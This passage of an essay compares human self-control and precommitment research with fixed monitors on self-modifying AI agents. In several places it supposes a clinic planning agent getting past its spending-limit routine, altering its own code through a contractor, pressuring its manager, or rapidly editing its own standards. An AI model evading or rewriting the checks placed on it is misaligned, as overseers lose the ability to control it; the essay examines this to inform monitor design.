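Byrnes argues that the striker's desire for freedom ultimately comes from innate drives too, so the strike is a conflict between drives rather than a victory of reason over an innate drive. To explain why someone cares about freedom and not about ironing banknotes, we would have to cite something else the person cares about, and then explain that. He thinks the explanations must end with something that simply feels good or bad. He adds that MuZero, a game-playing program, would act randomly forever if its reward were always zero, and that researchers have found cell groups in the rodent hypothalamus that produce parenting and social behaviour as well as aggression.

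This makes it plausible that some innate reward lies behind every motive, but it doesn't show which reward lies behind a hunger strike. Byrnes concedes that this drive is much less obvious than hunger. He suspects that it involves social instincts such as pride, which he thinks also help explain willpower. His claim will be hard to test until somebody identifies the circuits, because a theorist can nearly always find some reward to explain a choice after the fact.

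Even if Byrnes is right, his reply doesn't show that innate rewards keep a person's goals stable. The hunger striker probably had much the same innate drives a year earlier, when he ate three meals a day and had no interest in politics. His beliefs and circumstances changed, and different rewards came to dominate his decisions. Herd likewise thinks people can adopt explicit goals largely inconsistent with their innate ones.

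### Drives that change with experience

The Steering Subsystem isn't completely fixed either. Byrnes cites a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes the animal more aggressive if it keeps winning fights, and one in rats that raises the baseline appetite for salt after repeated, dangerous shortages. Chen and Macosko add that puberty, body fat and social dominance can change the relative strength of an animal's drives.

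Byrnes thinks these changes involve only a few adjustable settings, whereas learning in the cortex can involve an enormous number. The aggression circuit, for instance, might do little more than count victories. Chen and Macosko compare such changes to updating the variables in a program while its code stays the same. On this view, genes fix the rule by which a drive changes, and experience determines its current strength.

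The standard here changes according to a rule that was there from the start, so it is neither a fixed baseline nor a rolling one that is replaced each time the animal learns something. This also differs from remeasuring the van's brakes, which leaves the requirement to stop in place, because a mouse's priorities change when it becomes more aggressive.

An animal's learned behaviour can affect its innate drives. A mouse that learns to pick weaker opponents will win more often, and its victories may make it more aggressive. Its cortex can change the hypothalamus's setting for aggression through the mouse's behaviour, without direct access to that setting.

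### Semaglutide

People can change their drives on purpose. Byrnes imagines someone thinking "I am going to surgically alter my own Steering Subsystem" and the Steering Subsystem giving that thought a high valence. Its circuits respond only to the predictions that accompany the thought and to the state of the body, and they don't necessarily include a rule that protects them from change. Omohundro's agent, by contrast, would reject a change to its utility function because it understood the consequences.

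Taking semaglutide is a much milder version of this. The drug, usually injected weekly, imitates GLP-1, an appetite-reducing hormone that the gut releases after meals. In 2021, Wilding and colleagues reported STEP 1, a randomised trial in 1,961 adults who were overweight or obese and didn't have diabetes. Everyone received advice on diet and exercise along with either semaglutide or a placebo. After 68 weeks, average body weight had fallen by 14.9% with semaglutide and 2.4% with the placebo.

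Weight loss alone doesn't show that a drive has changed, since people can also lose weight by resisting the same hunger more often. In a smaller 2017 trial, Blundell and colleagues measured appetite itself. Thirty people with obesity took semaglutide for 12 weeks and a placebo for another 12, in random order, and ate as much as they liked at test meals after each period. On semaglutide they consumed about 24% less energy and reported less hunger and fewer cravings, so they weren't just resisting the same hunger.

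Semaglutide probably acts on more than the reward function. According to Chen and Macosko, hundreds of cell populations in the Steering Subsystem have GLP-1 receptors, but so do parts of the Learning Subsystem. In addiction research, drugs that act on these receptors work through the striatum to affect craving and through the hippocampus to affect the response to situations that prompt drug use. Semaglutide may therefore change both innate signals and learned responses to food.

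A hunger striker acts against hunger without changing the drive itself, whereas someone who takes semaglutide weakens the drive. The patient can't edit the hypothalamus directly but can alter it indirectly by taking a prescribed drug, much as the clinic's planner could change its own code by hiring a contractor. If Byrnes is right, the decision to take the drug also rests on innate rewards, perhaps a fear of illness or a wish for other people's approval, so one drive leads the patient to weaken another.

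Weakening appetite may even serve its original purpose. Chen and Macosko point out that the human drive to eat calorie-dense food evolved in a very different environment and now contributes to obesity. A patient who eats less because of semaglutide may end up better nourished and healthier than one whose appetite is unchanged.

But the change may not last after treatment ends. In a follow-up of 327 people from STEP 1, those who had taken semaglutide regained about two-thirds of their lost weight within a year of stopping both the drug and the lifestyle programme. Much of their appetite had probably returned, so a patient who wants to keep their appetite low may have to keep taking the drug.

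## Human self-control and where the comparison fails

A patient who takes semaglutide weakens a drive, but more often people try to keep to a plan despite their drives. Self-control is the ability to act on a plan or standard while tempted to do something else. It can seem to involve a monitor, because something in the person seems to compare what he is about to do with a standard and hold him back. The psychiatrist George Ainslie, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky explained self-control in quite different ways, and Ainslie's explanation doesn't include a monitor.

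### A preference that reverses while the goal stays the same

*Précis of Breakdown of Will* (Ainslie, 2005) describes conventional theories as having a governing faculty, such as the ego, that discounts future rewards at a constant rate. Each day of delay cuts a reward's value by the same proportion, as the discount factor γ did in the formal models. Ainslie argues instead for hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. A review of his 2001 book *Breakdown of Will* describes evidence from animal studies, experiments with people, clinical observation and neuroanatomy. Ainslie also reports that when he asks a roomful of people to choose between $100 now and $200 in three years, more than half usually take the $100. Nearly all of them prefer $200 in nine years to $100 in six, although this is the same choice with six years added to both delays.

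A simple hyperbolic rule is

value = amount / (1 + delay in days).

Suppose a person can have 50 on a certain day or 100 three days later.

| When the person chooses | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100 | Preferred |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Ten days before the 50 is due | 50/11 = 4.5 | 100/14 = 7.1 | The 100 |
| Two days before | 50/3 = 16.7 | 100/6 = 16.7 | Neither |
| On the day | 50/1 = 50 | 100/4 = 25 | The 50 |

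This can't happen with a constant discount rate. If each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, the three extra days multiply the value of the 100 by about 0.73, so the person prefers it to the 50 no matter when they choose.

The person's goal did not change, because he applied the same rule of valuation throughout and only the delays changed. A monitor that stored the rule and checked whether he still followed it would find nothing wrong on the day he took the 50. To prevent the reversal, it would have to store and enforce the earlier decision, and nothing in the rule justifies ranking a decision from ten days ago above today's. Everitt's agents avoid the problem because they discount at a constant rate. An agent that discounted hyperbolically and could rewrite itself would have a reason, ten days ahead, to replace its own rule to secure the 100, since under the old rule it would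 later take the 50.

People sometimes wait for the 100 even when they could take the 50 immediately. Ainslie argues that they do this because they treat today's choice as a prediction of later ones. Suppose the same choice comes up every day for 30 days. By the formula above, a person on the first day values taking the 50 every time at about 200 in total, and waiting every time at about 226. If he believes that giving in today means he will keep giving in, he will find waiting more attractive.

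In *"Eyes Open" Self-Control*, Ainslie calls the result a self-enforcing contract that needs neither a separate faculty of will nor brain centres with incompatible goals. The contract is fragile because only the person's expectations about himself hold it together. If he can convince himself that his birthday doesn't count, he can take the 50 today and still expect to wait tomorrow. Ainslie also accepts that nobody could then work out a unique choice from the rewards alone, because the choice depends partly on the person's own forecast of it.

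### Desires about desires

Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) is about conflicts that can occur at a single moment. Someone who wants a drug has a first-order desire. If he also wants not to want it, he has a second-order desire. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act. A person can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving to understand them, without wanting the craving to make him take the drug.

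Frankfurt compared two addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. When the craving defeats him, he feels moved by a force other than his own will. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, may have the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which wins. Both may take the drug equally often, but only the unwilling addict is capable of self-control in Frankfurt's sense.

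A third addict in the essay is glad of his addiction and would try to renew it if it began to fade. An unwilling addict could become this willing one without any change in his craving or in how often he took the drug. He would have gone from wanting to resist the craving to wanting to act on it, but a monitor that counted doses would have recorded no change.

Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order volition is only another desire, so it isn't clear why it should represent the person when the craving doesn't. If a third-order desire has to endorse it, that desire needs endorsing too. Frankfurt had anticipated this regress and answered that a person can end it by identifying decisively with one of his desires. Goertzel faced the same regress with his Goal Evaluator and its Chinese Grandparent, and he also chose where to stop. But he could stop it with hard-wired code,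 whereas a person's decisive commitment is stored in the same brain as everything else he might change his mind about.

### Minsky's case for keeping the controls out of reach

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky described the mind as a large collection of simple processes, which he called agents, grouped into agencies. In a section called *The Conservative Self*, he recalls getting bored and sleepy while trying to work on a problem. He imagined that a competitor, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it first, and the wish to frustrate Challenger kept him working for a while, even though Challenger had never been interested in that sort of problem. Minsky wondered why he needed a fantasy when telling himself to stay awake would have been simpler.

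Minsky answered that direct control would be too dangerous. If the agency that works could switch off sleep, people would quickly wear out their bodies, and a species that could switch off hunger or pain would soon be extinct. He concluded that evolution must have removed the direct connections, so that one agency can influence another only indirectly, for example by imagining a rival. He worried even more about pleasure, because people who could produce the pleasure of success at will would have no need to accomplish anything.

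Roundabout control is also imprecise. In *Emotional Exploitation*, part of his later book *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky points out that someone who uses anger to stay awake may relapse if he doesn't get angry enough, and may forget what he was trying to do if he gets too angry.

Minsky's *Long-Range Plans* suggests that people keep to their most ambitious projects by relying on slower-changing agencies that operate over longer spans of time, including those that hold their ideals about what sort of person to be. According to *Ideals*, these ideals form in childhood, and older agencies influence the making of newer ones. Someone who changes his mind about an ordinary matter can use the same ideals to change it back if it goes badly, but Minsky warned that if he changes the ideals themselves, nothing is left to turn him back. This is much the same as the reason for giving an agent a fixed baseline.

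Minsky did not want the baseline to be completely fixed, however. He thought people who changed their minds too recklessly could never depend on themselves, but in *Self-Models and Self-Consistency* he adds that changing oneself in ways that prevent further change would be especially dangerous.

The evolutionary part of the argument is plausible, but Minsky offers little direct evidence for it. Evolution may never have produced the direct connections, so their absence doesn't show that they were harmful. People also have many indirect ways to interfere with their drives, such as coffee and appetite drugs that act on the hypothalamus.

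### Putting an option out of reach

In *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, the economist Schelling (1980) asked why people find it so hard to do what they have already decided to do, and how New Year's Day helps them. He was especially interested in tactics that don't depend on resolve. In a 1984 paper he listed some, such as giving your car keys to somebody else, ordering lunch in advance, keeping no liquor in the house, or having someone leave you at a motel without a telephone until you have done eight hours' work. These are forms of precommitment, in which a person acts now to restrict what they can do later.

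The standard example comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. He blocks their ears with wax and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. Jon Elster, a social theorist, used the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) to define what it means to bind oneself. One of his conditions is that the decision to bind oneself must set up a causal process in the outside world. A silent vow doesn't qualify, because the person who made it can silently drop it.

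Ulysses having himself tied to the mast is the form of human self-control closest to giving an agent a fixed baseline. He sets the standard in advance, and the crew enforce it without asking him again. He can't change it during the song because his hands are tied and the crew, with wax in their ears, can't hear his arguments. But the wax also keeps them from learning anything new. If Ulysses saw the ship heading for a rock and shouted a warning, the crew would only tie him tighter.

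Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested a gentler form of precommitment in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006). They surveyed 1,777 present and former clients of a bank in the Philippines. The bank then offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that they could not draw on until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid no more interest than an ordinary account, so its only attraction was the restriction. Of those offered the account, 202 (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group that received the offer, including those who turned it down, than in the control group.

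The other 72% of the offered group declined. Some may have had no trouble saving, and others may have needed the money within reach, so declining doesn't show that they lacked self-control. It limits the comparison with an agent's monitor, though, because the experiment tested the restriction on people who had chosen it, and the clinic's planner did not choose its spending limit.

The bank also allowed early withdrawal in an emergency if the client brought a hospital bill, a relative's death certificate or official proof of having moved away. This made the restriction less harmful when circumstances changed, but someone at the bank had to judge the documents.

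Precommitment can fail even if nothing unexpected happens, because people misjudge what they will be able to do. In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John studied another savings product in the Philippines, whose clients promised to make regular deposits and chose their own penalty for stopping. Average savings rose substantially, but 55% of the clients who signed up defaulted and paid the penalty. Many would probably have been better off without the contract.

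In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster retracted part of his earlier comparison between self-binding and constitutions, because the people who write constitutions are mostly trying to bind others. Similarly, a monitor usually binds the agent rather than the designer who installs it, as when the manager limits what the planner can spend.

### Whether the inner monitor tires

For years, many psychologists explained failures of self-control by ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply of mental energy. Minsky had used a similar image in *Self-Control*, writing that telling oneself to keep going works at first and then fails as though an engine had run out of fuel. If that were literally true, people would have an inner monitor that anyone could get past by making it work hard first.

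The best-known early experiment seemed to show this. Baumeister and colleagues (1998) seated hungry students in front of fresh chocolate biscuits and a bowl of radishes, and told some of them to eat only radishes. Afterwards everyone tried a puzzle that had no solution. The students who had resisted the biscuits gave up after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 for those who had been free to eat them. A 2010 review of 198 such tests found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the depleted group would do worse than one from the control group about 67% of the time.

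Large tests that fixed their methods in advance found almost no depletion effect. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) combined results from 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants. Some participants first did a letter-spotting task that required them to hold back many responses, and then everyone did a second task that required self-control. The average effect size was 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Baumeister and Vohs objected that the letter task was a poor way to deplete self-control.

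Kathleen Vohs, who had long worked on ego depletion with Baumeister, then led a test with different procedures on 3,531 people in 36 laboratories (Vohs, Schmeichel et al., 2021). The main analysis found an effect of 0.06, not statistically significant. At that size, a depleted person would do worse than a non-depleted one about 52% of the time. The data were about four times as likely under no effect as under the effect the researchers had expected. When the researchers included participants whom their rules excluded, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant, so a very small effect remains possible.

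These experiments remove the best evidence for a special supply of willpower that a short effort uses up. Their tasks took only minutes, so they don't show that a person has as much self-control after a night without sleep as on a normal morning. Ainslie had objected to such "strength" models on other grounds. *"Eyes Open" Self-Control* argues that a satisfactory theory has to explain how someone can resist a temptation while paying full attention to it, and on the basis of his best prospects at that moment. If that is right, people who give in at the end of a long day may have changed their estimate of what resisting is worth, rather than worn out a monitor. The spending routine at the clinic doesn't get tired either, so a planner that wants to get past it can't rely on the kind of depletion the radish experiment reported.

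### Which level restrains which

In the clinic, a simple routine restrains a complicated planner, whereas the more reflective part of Frankfurt's addict tries to restrain a simple craving. Most everyday talk of willpower also assumes that the reflective part does the restraining, so picturing the fixed monitor as an AI's conscience or will matches it with the wrong part of the person.

Sleep is a better match. *When Willpower Attacks*, a forum post, warns that strong willpower can be harmful or even fatal. It points out that people left alone settle into about eight hours of sleep a night, and that willpower lets them override this. Here the older, simpler process protects the person from their own deliberate planning. Sleepiness also acts by degrees, first making work unpleasant and eventually stopping it whether or not the person agrees.

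Minsky also imagined a monitor that sits above what it watches. He called it a B-brain, and it observes only the activity of an A-brain, which deals with the outside world. The B-brain doesn't need to understand the A-brain's goals. It might notice that the A-brain is repeating itself and make it stop. It can also interrupt useful work, because adding up a long column of numbers looks repetitive too. A B-brain could therefore stop a person from getting stuck without holding them to any particular goal.

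### Who can change the standard, and how fast

People can't store their resolutions where they are unable to change them. A dieter who decides that the holidays don't count has changed his standard without changing anything outside his head, and may not notice. Precommitment therefore relies on external constraints such as banks, crews and locked doors. The comparison is helpful here because the designer of a self-modifying agent has the same reason to put the monitor outside the part that changes. In both cases, whoever controls the constraint can still be influenced, since a saver who can't open his account can plead with the bank clerk and the planner can alarm the manager.

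A self-modifying agent can change much faster than a person. Tallam notes that people's descriptions of themselves are only weakly connected to what they do, so someone can say he has changed without behaving differently. Habits, friends and circumstances slow him down, and other people have time to object. An agent that reads its self-description before every task can behave differently as soon as it edits the file. Minsky's slow agencies also give people some protection that nobody had to design, since a temptation can come and go in an afternoon while a person's character hardly changes. Unless somebody makes a self-modifying agent's deepest standards slower to change, it may be able to edit them as quickly as its most trivial notes.

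Software also has an advantage over people because an operator can copy it. The clinic can store the original planner, run it beside the current one and compare their orders. A person can leave himself a letter or ask an old friend whether he has changed, but he reads the letter with his present mind, and the friend has changed as well. Nobody has been able to restore or consult an earlier version of a person, so evidence about human self-control can't show how well this would work.

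### Between times or between goals

The savers in the Philippines wanted savings when they opened the account and presumably still wanted them later, when they would have liked to spend the money. As in the reversal between the 50 and the 100, the change in preference is temporary, so removing the temptation helps because the person returns to his earlier preference once the moment has passed. With goal drift, the later agent no longer wants what the earlier one did, however far ahead it plans, and it might never return to the earlier goal.

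Derek Parfit described a human case of the second kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit a large estate in several years. He plans to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to, and years later he asks.

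The document works the same way as the bank account. The bank doesn't need to know whether the client is giving in to a passing temptation or has stopped caring about savings, and the wife can refuse without knowing why her husband changed his mind. The best argument for the comparison is that whether a restriction will hold depends on who can lift it, which is much the same for a person who is tempted, a person whose ideals have changed and a machine.

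It is harder to say whether the restriction *should* hold. The young man asked his wife to treat the loss of his ideals as if he himself had ceased to exist, which would favour his original self. But the older man may have learned something, for example that the peasants would have to sell the land to pay its taxes, and then refusing him would defeat the purpose of the promise. This is Goertzel's difficulty with keeping the spirit of a goal, and philosophers have not agreed on what the wife ought to do. The nobleman is also imaginary, and field experiments on commitment devices offer little evidence about binding someone whose goals have changed, because they mostly concern saving, smoking and exercise, where people's aims hardly change.

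### Whether a person is several agents

The comparison is easier to believe if a person contains several agents, one of which could watch another. Schelling's title describes a contest, and Ainslie's work can be read in a similar way. Ribbonfarm's *The Government Within* (2013) presents Ainslie's "picoeconomics" as the study of a very small economy inside the mind, and sets it beside Minsky's society of agents. Minsky (1984) thought it too simple to picture the self as one uncomplicated entity with well-defined wishes. Picturing several agents explains some familiar experiences. At midnight, part of a person wants to sleep because he is tired, part wants to sleep because tomorrow is important, and part wants to stay up to put off tomorrow.

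Ribbonfarm also warns that the picture has conceptual problems, since a mechanism is not a person. If a little planner inside the head explains how someone plans, something else has to explain how the little planner plans. Minsky avoids this regress by making his agents too simple to plan, but then they aren't agents in the sense that rivalry requires.

Neuroscience also raises doubt about whether a person contains several agents. Planning several steps ahead seems to require much of the higher brain to work together, so a person can probably work out only one plan at a time. On this view, goals compete for attention in parallel but don't make plans against each other. The whole person plans for one goal until another interrupts. Those who favour several agents reply that much sophisticated processing happens outside awareness, and that self-deception looks very much like one goal outwitting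 another.

People can be cunning with themselves, as the reply says, but this doesn't require a second planner. Suppose someone who is saving money finds himself ordering a pizza before he can think about the price. He may just have learned that he gets the pizza when he hurries and doesn't when he stops to think. Such learned associations can defeat a standard even if no part of the mind understands the standard.

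The comparison with AI depends on how well each side can plan against the other. The man with the pizza has a few seconds to evade his standard before he remembers it, and the same brain both holds the standard and evades it. The clinic's planner could spend weeks working out how to get an order past a routine that only adds up invoices.
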